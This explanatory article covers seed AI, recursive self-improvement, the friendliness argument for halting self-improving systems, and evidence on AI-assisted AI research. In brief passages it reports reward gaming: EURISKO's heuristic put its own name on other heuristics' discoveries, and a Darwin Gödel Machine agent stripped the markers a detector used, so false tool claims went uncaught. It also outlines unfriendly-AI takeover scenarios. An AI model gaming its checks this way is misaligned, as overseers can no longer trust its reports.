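# Seed AI, the unfriendly intelligence explosion, and the proposal to halt self-improving systems until friendliness is solved

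## What a seed AI is and how the argument runs

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence (AI) that can understand and improve its own workings, including the part that does the improving. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, introduced the term around 2000, when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (since 2012 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He and others have argued that such a system could quickly become far more intelligent than humans while pursuing goals hostile or indifferent to people. Some who accept the argument conclude that developers should halt any attempt already under way until somebody knows how to make the outcome good for humanity.

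The argument draws on engineering, economics, moral philosophy and computer security, and a reader may well accept one part and reject another. It also relies on a few terms that people use loosely.

### The vocabulary

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are in turn better at building the next. A chess program that plays against itself all night gets stronger, but this isn't recursive because its method of learning stays the same. The improvement would be recursive if the program found a better way of learning, which then helped it find the next one sooner. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) likewise describes RSI as increasing a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at some task. Full RSI is the extreme case, in which an AI designs and builds its successor with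 no human involvement.

An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that speeds up with each round and carries capability far past the human level. If one redesign takes a year, the next six months and the one after that three, the process is accelerating in this way. If the rounds take one year, then two, then four, because the remaining problems get harder faster than the designers improve, there is no explosion, though each system may still be better than the last. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI, at any speed. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) contrasted a slow takeoff of months or years with a "hard" one of weeks or hours.

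"Singularity" is the least precise of these terms. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) credits the mathematician John von Neumann with an early use of the word, for a point beyond which accelerating technology would end human affairs as we know them. Vinge used it more narrowly, for the arrival of superhuman intellect. Ordinary inventions arriving too fast for anyone to follow would therefore be a singularity in von Neumann's sense but not in Vinge's. Yudkowsky used the word in Vinge's sense in 2001. Zhang and colleagues describe the singularity as the supposed end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads there, and RSI as the mechanism that drives that process.

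Friendly and unfriendly are Yudkowsky's terms for an advanced AI whose effects are, or are not, reliably good for humanity. They describe outcomes, so a polite machine can still be unfriendly. In one of his examples, a friendly traffic controller sends cars to whichever side of the road in fact produces fewer accidents, even if one of its programmers had the wrong idea about left and right. His example of an unfriendly AI was a story he recalled hearing from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Someone asks an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing everybody. The AI need not be malicious to do this. The Singularity Institute's summary of its own work likewise said the real danger is that people need scarce resources to live and an AI may have other uses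 for those resources.

The friendliness problem is how to build an AI that is friendly and stays friendly as it improves. Researchers today mostly speak of alignment, though the two words don't mean exactly the same thing. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of research on catastrophic risk from AI, calls a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity as a whole. By this definition, an AI aligned with a dictator might be unfriendly.

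### Self-rewriting programs, AI-built successors and AI-assisted laboratories

A program can rewrite itself without becoming more capable, as polymorphic computer viruses do. Zhang and colleagues put these viruses at the lowest level of a scale devised by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Systems at the next level, which Yampolskiy calls weak recursive self-improvement (RSI), improve their performance within a fixed framework, with diminishing returns. Software that searches automatically for better neural-network designs is an example. Systems at the highest level, strong RSI, improve their own ability to improve. Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly achieved this.

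Much early writing described a seed AI as a program that rewrites itself. The *Seed AI* entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, defines it as a general AI that starts with minimal intelligence and recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention. In a present-day language model, however, most of the ability lies in billions of numerical weights set during training, so editing the surrounding code changes little of it.

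An AI that builds a successor can leave itself unchanged. It might write the training code for a new model, prepare the data and run the training, after which both models exist side by side. The loop then runs across generations, and the time each round takes (the generation time) includes all of the training. The question about goals also changes, from whether a program's goals survive its own edits to whether the new system has the builder's goals at all. The builder has the same reason to worry about this as its own makers had.

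In an AI-assisted laboratory, people still do part of the research. AI companies already work this way, with language models writing much of the code while people set the research priorities and review the models' work. This is recursive self-improvement in a broad sense if the resulting models are better at research, but the human share of the work limits the pace. If people need three months to choose the experiments and check the results, each round takes at least three months, no matter how capable the models become. Someone who says "AI is improving itself" may mean any of these cases, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

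### From Good to Yudkowsky

The core of the argument predates the term "seed AI". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

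The first step follows from Good's definition, since a machine that is better than people at everything intellectual is also better at designing machines. The claim that these improvements would then build into an explosion needs separate support, and Good only asserted that it would "unquestionably" happen. He also didn't think anyone should hold back, and he opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

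Good had described an intelligence explosion in print six years before this paper, which Burden and colleagues credit with the first statement of the idea. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012), quotes a 1959 passage in which Good foresaw either a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and thought it important to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". According to Muehlhauser's timeline, Good doubted in 1970 that people could simply switch the power off, because the machine might by then have chosen its own operators. In 1982 Good raised the possibility of building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems on which an ethical machine depends, the reverse of the order in the later proposal to halt.

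Yudkowsky began with a similar confidence. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) described the technologies and efforts that would take the world from 2000 to smarter-than-human intelligence. The method was a seed AI that would enhance itself to the level where it "can decide what to do next". Leaving that decision to the machine makes sense if intelligence leads to goodness, as Yudkowsky had believed in the late 1990s.

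In a later essay, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky reconstructed what he had thought in 1997. He had worked out his own ethics by thinking hard, and a chimpanzee cannot follow the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation. Intelligence therefore seemed to him to have a great deal to do with morality, and he expected a superintelligence to be moral to a superhuman degree. When somebody objected that cleverness and goodness are different things, he took it for denial. He also thought there was nothing to lose by building a superintelligence, because it would probably discover real moral value if any existed, and if none did, a world in which an AI kills everyone would be no worse than the present one.

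By June 2001 Yudkowsky had partly changed his position. *Creating Friendly AI* grew out of a longer document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which he had split that May into one text on how to build a seed AI and another on how to make it friendly. He told readers of his earlier work that he no longer proposed to base the design on objective morality. He now held that programmers must build friendliness into the structure of the goal system, so that the AI would want to learn what is good and could recover from its makers' mistakes. He still did not advocate stopping. In the book's chapter on policy, the headings for regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) are marked with minus signs, and the heading for selective support is marked with a plus.

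In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky dated the real break to when he first understood a certain idea "in full generality". According to a summary that LessWrong members attached to a rerun of the post, the idea was that of an optimization process, meaning anything that steers the world towards a target, whatever that target is. Natural selection and chess programs are examples. On this view, a superintelligence is extremely good at hitting its target, but its skill doesn't indicate what that target is. Yudkowsky warned that he was unsure of the order of these events, and even of the years.

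His use of the term seed AI also shifted. The 2001 glossary defines it by self-understanding and self-improvement alone. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI: This is how we do it*, a message to a mailing list, added friendliness to the definition and guessed that 80% of the work would be building general intelligence, 10% making it self-improving and 10% making it friendly. Under that definition, an unfriendly seed AI would be a contradiction in terms. The argument for a halt is only about unfriendly seed AI, so it requires the 2001 definition.

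### The premises

The argument below combines Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky's change of mind about goals, and a later view about what developers should do. No single author wrote it in this form.

1. An AI system can come to improve its own capacity to improve.
2. The loop can accelerate until people are too slow to respond.
3. Greater intelligence does not bring friendly goals.
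4. Whatever goals the system has at takeoff persist, or drift without becoming friendly.
5. Nobody could correct the result afterwards.
6. People can solve the friendliness problem, but more slowly than they can increase capability.

Conclusion: developers should halt running attempts first, and solve friendliness before they resume.

Here, halting means stopping self-improving systems that are already running or in training, and not restarting them until the developers have met a stated condition. A waiting period is a weaker measure that requires a fixed delay before a new model may help build its successor, which slows the self-improvement loop without stopping it. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky described an earlier, more limited kind of halt, a "controlled ascent" feature that would save the state of a self-improving program and suspend it if its improvement suddenly accelerated.

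The six premises support the conclusion in different ways. Without premise 1, there would be no system of this kind to halt. Without premise 5, developers could try, fail and repair the damage, which might well be better than waiting. Premises 3 and 4 rule out two ways the problem might resolve itself: the system might become good as it becomes more intelligent, or its goals might improve as it rebuilds itself. If people could rely on either, the case for a halt would fail.

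Premise 2, about speed, is not strictly necessary, because a loop that took twenty years could still end in something nobody could undo, for instance if whole economies had come to depend on the systems. But it makes premise 5 more likely. It also explains the word "first" in the conclusion, because people could watch a slow loop for bad signs and stop it when they saw them, but they would have to stop a fast one before any signs appeared.

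Premise 6 claims that friendliness lags behind capability and that people can solve friendliness. The conclusion needs the first claim, because without a lag there would be nothing to wait for. (If Yudkowsky's 10% had been right, the wait might have been short.) The first claim also supplies an assumption missing from the other premises, that a system which took off now would not start with friendly goals. If it did start with them and kept them, it would not be dangerous. The second claim affects only the length of the halt, since without it the argument would be for a permanent ban.

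The argument does not require certainty about its premises. Yudkowsky used the example of a toll bridge, in which a cautious revenue forecast assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. His list of assumptions that are cautious in the engineer's sense includes ones similar to premises 2, 4 and 5: a takeoff within weeks or hours, drastic changes to the AI's mind that its friendliness must survive, and no chance to recover from an error in the first version. He also thought a very rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome, but a designer could plan for one while thinking it improbable.

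A moderate probability for each of premises 2 to 5 can therefore be enough, although the probabilities multiply. Give each an even chance, on the supposition that the ones before it hold, and the chance of all four is about 6%; at 70% each it is 24%. (These figures are only illustrations, and they leave out the slow route to the same end.) Whether 6% justifies a halt depends on a comparison:

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*

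Here *p* is the probability of catastrophe if the attempts continue, *q* the probability if developers halt first, *L* the size of the loss and *C* the harm from waiting. The six premises mainly concern *p*. A halt that half the developers ignored might leave *q* almost as high as *p*, and a long halt would delay any good the systems could do. Someone could therefore accept all six premises and still reject the conclusion.

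## How AI systems improve AI systems, and how far the loop has closed

Premise 1 is that an AI system can come to improve its own capacity to improve. Whether this is true depends on how many steps of the improvement process the AI performs, and whether it performs them better after each improvement. A machine's involvement in the process isn't enough to establish the premise, because people have used computers to design better computers for decades.

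### One round of the loop

A round of improvement has five steps. Somebody or something proposes a change, implements it, tests it, decides whether to keep it, and uses whatever survives in the next round. Suppose a laboratory wants a language model to learn more from the same amount of text. A researcher proposes a new way of ordering the training data, and an engineer writes the code. They train two small models, one on the old ordering and one on the new, and compare the scores. If the new ordering gives better scores, and still does at larger sizes, the laboratory uses it to train the next large model.

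An AI system could take over any of these steps. It might write the code while people do everything else, or propose a hundred orderings for people to choose from. The loop is fully closed only when no step requires a person.

The test has the most influence on how the system changes. Each round keeps what scores well, so after many rounds the system will be good at whatever the test measures, even if the people who wrote it meant to measure something else. Whoever writes the test therefore keeps some control over how the system develops.

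In the original picture, a seed AI would understand its own source code roughly as its programmers did and rewrite it. Today's loop involves several parts of an AI system, and each takes a different length of time to change. A new chip takes years to design and manufacture. A new training method shows its full effect only in a large training run, which can take months. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, takes days or weeks. The software around a model, often called the scaffold, gives the model tools, instructions and a record of what it has done so far. It is ordinary code, so a programmer can change it in minutes.

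A model that rewrites its own scaffold comes closest to the original idea of seed AI, because it edits readable code that governs its behaviour. Its weights stay the same, but a better scaffold can let it use more of the ability it already has.

### EURISKO and the Gödel machine

The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat made the best-known early attempt. His program AM (1976) explored elementary mathematics using more than two hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb for deciding what to try next. It started from simple ideas about sets and arrived at the natural numbers and the primes, but then stopped making interesting discoveries. Lenat thought that heuristics written for sets were of little use for numbers, and AM had no way to create new ones. Its successor, EURISKO, stored heuristics in the same form as the concepts they worked on, so a heuristic could modify other heuristics or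 itself. The program could therefore improve its own method of improvement.

EURISKO did best at a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget. Lenat entered its designs in the national tournament in 1981 and won, and he won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. The program did much of the proposing and testing in overnight runs, and Lenat did much of the selecting when he weeded its ideas in the morning. He credited the victory about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO.

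EURISKO's self-improvement never took off. In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1984) traced AM's early discoveries to a lucky match between mathematics and Lisp, the programming language Lenat had used. Mathematical concepts could be written as such short Lisp programs that a small edit to one often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics are longer and messier, and a small edit to one usually produced nonsense. EURISKO's scoring was also flawed, and one heuristic earned a top rating by looking for valuable discoveries and adding its own name to the list of their discoverers. By the mid-1980s Lenat had concluded that his programs knew too little about the world and had turned to Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand.

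In 2003 the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described an ideal self-improver called the Gödel machine. It could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite would serve its goal. The design remains essentially theoretical because hardly anyone can prove in advance that a change to real software will be useful.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

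In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their system improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the scaffold that lets it work on software. At first the agent could do little more than run commands and overwrite whole files.

In each round the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. A language model reads the records of tasks on which that agent failed and suggests a change. The agent then makes the change in a copy of its own code, and the copy joins the archive if it still works. After 80 rounds the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.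 The changes included tools for editing particular lines, a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best, and a record of what had already failed.

Better scores alone would not show recursion, because a fixed designer can also improve a product repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications. This version also improved, but it ended with a lower score. That is direct evidence for premise 1 on a small scale, since the agents' gains at coding also made them better at modifying agents.

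Much stayed fixed, however. The weights of the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench run, never changed. The researchers wrote the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the tests came from benchmarks that other people had built from existing software projects and exercises. A scaffold can only bring out what the model is capable of, so the weights limit how far the process can go.

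The researchers also ran into the same problem as EURISKO. In a side experiment, they asked the system to reduce how often the model falsely claimed to have run a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on, but the model still made the false claims.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov et al., 2025) improves programs other than its own. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. Google's Gemini models propose edits. The system runs and scores each edited program, stores the good ones, and shows the models some of them as starting points for further edits. The models' weights and the scoring function don't change during this process.

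AlphaEvolve's most publicised result was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than repeated use of a 1969 method requires. Its results on Google's own equipment matter more for the self-improvement loop. It found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers on average 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. It also proposed a circuit simplification, which engineers checked, for a future Google AI chip, and made one routine in Gemini's training 23% faster.

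That routine is only part of the training, so total training time fell by about 1%. Gemini is also the model that proposes AlphaEvolve's edits, so an AI system had sped up the making of its own successor. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate so far and said the feedback loop takes months.

In November 2025, the sceptical *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argued that even in evolutionary loops like these, people define the search space, the permitted changes and the measure of success. That was true of the measure of success in both cases. The paper also claimed that every self-improvement experiment had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, which is hard to reconcile with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 rounds six months earlier.

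Both systems needed a test that a computer could run thousands of times without supervision. Much of AI research has no such test. Nobody can score a research plan in a few seconds, and some ideas can be tested only with a very expensive training run. Finding out whether AI speeds up the whole process requires evidence from inside a company that is using AI to do AI research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

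Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, allowed an outside assessment in 2026. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, worked there for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR studied the benchmark scores of unreleased models, figures on training compute (the computation used in training), headcounts, staff surveys and internal documents, and interviewed about fifteen members of staff. The blogger thezvi, who quotes METR's account at length, notes that the interviews left out some especially sensitive topics.

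The central estimate comes from the benchmark scores. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into a single index, its own version of one that the research group Epoch AI publishes. METR found that since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before. If it used to go up ten points a year, it now goes up nineteen. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and Infobae give several other figures that belong beside this one:

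| Estimate | Rate of progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR, from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, October 2026 | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic, with the release of its model Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |

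The 95% interval reflects the scatter of the scores around one fitted trend and doesn't include uncertainty about the choice of method. The wider range extends down to 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration. The figure of 1.4 also fits poorly with the stronger interpretations of the report. METR warned that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the later speedup would be a return to normal.

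The measured pace of progress depends heavily on whether unreleased models are included. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's 1.7 because METR included newer models. Someone who looked only at released models, thezvi concedes, could argue that progress jumped once, in the spring with the Mythos models, and otherwise kept the same pace. El Louadi's curves show no bend, but they end in the third quarter of 2025, just before the bend that METR found.

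A faster rate doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. METR was confident that the most obvious alternative, faster growth in training compute, was not the cause. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez considers others, such as a wave of hiring, a large new source of data, or a research breakthrough, and argues that these may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in the rate, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace.

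Outsiders can't check that 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reported that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and say which conclusions depended on the missing evidence, but it acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, as Lorica points out, and Anthropic turned down a few of its requests for data. METR's researchers disagreed about how to interpret even the evidence they did see.

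Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and help others go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public and may have wanted investors to hear that its research is accelerating. METR has less of an interest in the answer. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that AI companies give it free access to their models.

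METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether an answer is right. If models improve faster on these than on vaguer work, the index overstates the acceleration. METR also listed reasons it might have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had risen again very recently, and the index had at times lagged behind the models' practical effects. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the eleven weeks, and it had little confidence in its final view.

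The assessment is good evidence that AI-assisted research can speed up the improvement of AI, probably by a substantial amount, but it isn't evidence of full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people, with only some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. A single change in slope also can't show whether the rate of improvement will keep rising.

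Anthropic's own threshold for this is the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. In its August risk report, the company said it had not reached that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told American regulators that it now considered the threshold met. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, according to the filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). It still did not think its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

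### What the laboratories report about themselves

Before METR's visit, nearly everything the public knew about AI-led research came from the companies. The fullest account, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic said the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

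Staff estimates are higher still. In informal polls in October, users of the strongest internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be unaided, The Indian Express reports. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought. In May, it had been equally sceptical of an earlier Anthropic survey, criticising its sample size, its coarse questions and how it framed them (METR, 2026).

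One reason for this distrust is a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract. Afterwards, the programmers believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with it. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than those of late 2026, so the slowdown is probably a poor guide to AI's effect today. Programmers may well still misjudge how much AI helps them, though.

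Even if the twelvefold figure were accurate, the laboratory as a whole would speed up by much less. Suppose half of each round is work that AI makes twelve times as fast, and the other half is spent waiting for training runs and making decisions. The round then takes 1/2 + 1/24 of its former time, or about 54%, which makes it roughly 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic calls this Amdahl's law, after a rule in computing that the speed of a process is limited by the parts that haven't sped up. *My picture of the present in AI*, written in the spring of 2026, put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. The effect on overall progress would have been smaller, because that figure covers only engineering.

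Anthropic's controlled tests are more informative than its polls. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic acknowledges that the size of these speedups depends on how inefficient the original code was. Comparing the model with a person on the same code is fairer, and the model is clearly ahead on this task.

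Another experiment gave the agents more freedom to study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the results on a scale from 0%, for what the weak supervisor achieves alone, to 100%, for a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. A group of Claude agents designed every experiment they ran and reached 97% after 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

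Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had made a mistake, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the models can often spot a mistake that a researcher is about to make, but they would also overrule many good decisions.

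In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", which rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Humans still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the figure. Also in September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI added in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that people still set its research priorities. According to Help Net Security, people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully. OpenAI aims to have a fully fledged automated researcher by March 2028.

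Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected nearly full automation by the end of 2027. This assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude already does, but a company would presumably hand over the easiest work first.

### Open-ended research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested that assumption directly by giving AI agents two research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all of the engineering. The researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, turned out much the same.

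Two cases can't establish a general rate of failure, and both companies have released stronger models since. But the contrast with Anthropic's supervision experiment is suggestive. Agents did better than people in that experiment, where they had a numerical score to raise. In these two cases they had to produce work that an expert would accept, and the engineering wasn't enough to meet that standard.

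Ramez Naam, an American technologist and writer, questions whether the acceleration is happening. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he looked for signs of it in the published data, and he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, AI systems can make large gains on benchmarks while making little progress at research, the ability the loop depends on most. Naam wrote before METR published, could not have seen the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, and used data about a different company. Still, METR's finding about well-specified tasks doesn't answer his point, which is about research tasks.

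Anthropic has tested whether a model could stand in for its researchers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi cites scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5, and 62.8% for the unreleased Model 2. The scores fell and then clearly rose, so it would be rash to infer a trend from three results. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

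### The steps that still need people

AI systems propose plenty of changes once they have a problem to work on, but people still choose the problem. Anthropic says it now has many more ideas and prototypes than it can pursue, so the scarce skill is picking the few that merit an expensive experiment. One of its employees said that, as of May 2026, people have the ideas and the models implement, test and evaluate them far faster than before.

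AI systems have taken over more of implementation than of any other stage. People review the code, and by June their reviewing had become a bottleneck. Anthropic responded with an automated reviewer. In a retrospective check, the company found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai. The reviewer is itself a version of Claude, so it may share blind spots with the model that wrote the code.

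Models can also run an experiment from start to finish. But people usually define the measure of success, and they decide which results to believe. These tasks are harder to hand over than coding because a system that can alter how it is scored may raise its score without improving in any other way, as EURISKO and the Darwin Gödel Machine both illustrate. Noticing this takes more skill when the system is more capable.

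In a small experiment, a machine can decide whether to keep a change by comparing two numbers, and keeping it takes few resources. Building that change into a frontier model takes months of work and a lot of money, and so far people make that decision. They also decide when a finished model may start work on its successor. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a 14-day waiting period before a model starts that work, and a delay to the next large training run. He wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might soon be able to.

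## When repeated self-improvement accelerates and when it fades

An AI system that built its own successor would settle premise 1 but not premise 2, because the loop accelerates only if each improvement takes less time than the last. Economists have long studied the same problem in ordinary research, and much recent work on AI uses their equations.

### The growth equation

The usual starting point is a single equation:

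d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*

Here *A* is capability and d*A*/d*t* is the rate at which it rises. The constant *k* scales that rate, and the returns exponent *r* determines how much the rate depends on the capability already reached. If *r* is 0, the rate stays constant however capable the systems become. If *r* is 1, doubling capability doubles the rate, so growth is exponential, like compound interest. If *r* is above 1, doubling capability more than doubles the rate.

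Suppose capability starts at 1 and *k* is 0.7 a year. The three cases below start at the same pace but soon separate:

| Time since the start | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 2.9 | 4.1 | 11.1 |
| 2.86 years | 4.0 | 7.4 | no finite value |
| 5 years | 7.6 | 33 | no finite value |

When *r* is 1, capability doubles about once a year. When *r* is 0.5, the first doubling takes 14 months and each later one takes 41% longer than the one before. When *r* is 1.5, the first doubling takes ten months and each later one takes 29% less time than the one before. These shrinking intervals never add up to more than 2.86 years, however many there are, so in the model capability has passed every finite level by then. Mathematicians call this a singularity, a more exact use of the word than Vinge's or von Neumann's.

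The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially only until they run short of food, but the exponential equation still describes their early growth well. An equation with *r* above 1 could be similarly useful if it fitted a large part of a system's growth.

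Exponential growth is not necessarily an explosion. In a series of posts on the singularity, CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, gave the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest. The balance grows exponentially, but the owner never becomes unimaginably rich.

### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

The exponent can be derived from a model of research that the American economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

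d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

*L* is the number of researchers and δ is each one's productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only 41%, because some of them repeat one another's work or spend their time coordinating. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, the percentage growth that the same researchers achieve falls by 29% each time the technology doubles.

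With a fixed number of human researchers, *r* is 1 − β, so growth is slower than exponential if ideas get even slightly harder to find. Jones explained the exponential growth of technology by arguing that technology had allowed the population to grow, and with it the number of researchers.

AI could supply researchers much faster than population growth does. Let *A* be the efficiency with which AI systems use computing power, and *C* the amount of computing power available. If an AI system can do research as well as a person, the number of such researchers that a company can run is proportional to *C* × *A*. Putting this in place of *L* gives:

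d*A*/d*t* = δ × (*C* × *A*)^λ × *A*^(1 − β) = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

This is the original growth equation with *r* = 1 + λ − β. While *C* stays fixed, δ × *C*^λ is a constant that replaces *k*. The loop accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra researchers gained from each improvement outweigh the extra difficulty of finding the next one. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, *r* is 1.3. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, *r* is 0.7 and the percentage growth rate keeps falling, even though AI does all the research.

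In this derivation, the AI researchers increase in number but not in intelligence. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since real systems could also do research on raising their own intelligence. A labour explosion could still fall short of an intelligence explosion. Much recent progress has come from training models on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and Ord notes that even unlimited computing power might not make a system good at tasks that lack such a check.

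### Rounds and generation times

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI laboratory improves its systems in rounds. If *r* = 1.5 and *k* = 0.7, as before, but gains take effect only once every six months, each round adds 0.35 × *A*^1.5. Capability rises from 1 to 1.35, 1.90, 2.81, 4.47 and 7.77, and reaches about 15 after three years. In the continuous version, it becomes infinite before then.

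Growth in the six-month version is still faster than exponential. The first round multiplies capability by 1.35 and the sixth by 1.98. After five years capability is about 4,900, compared with 33 for continuous exponential growth from the same starting point.

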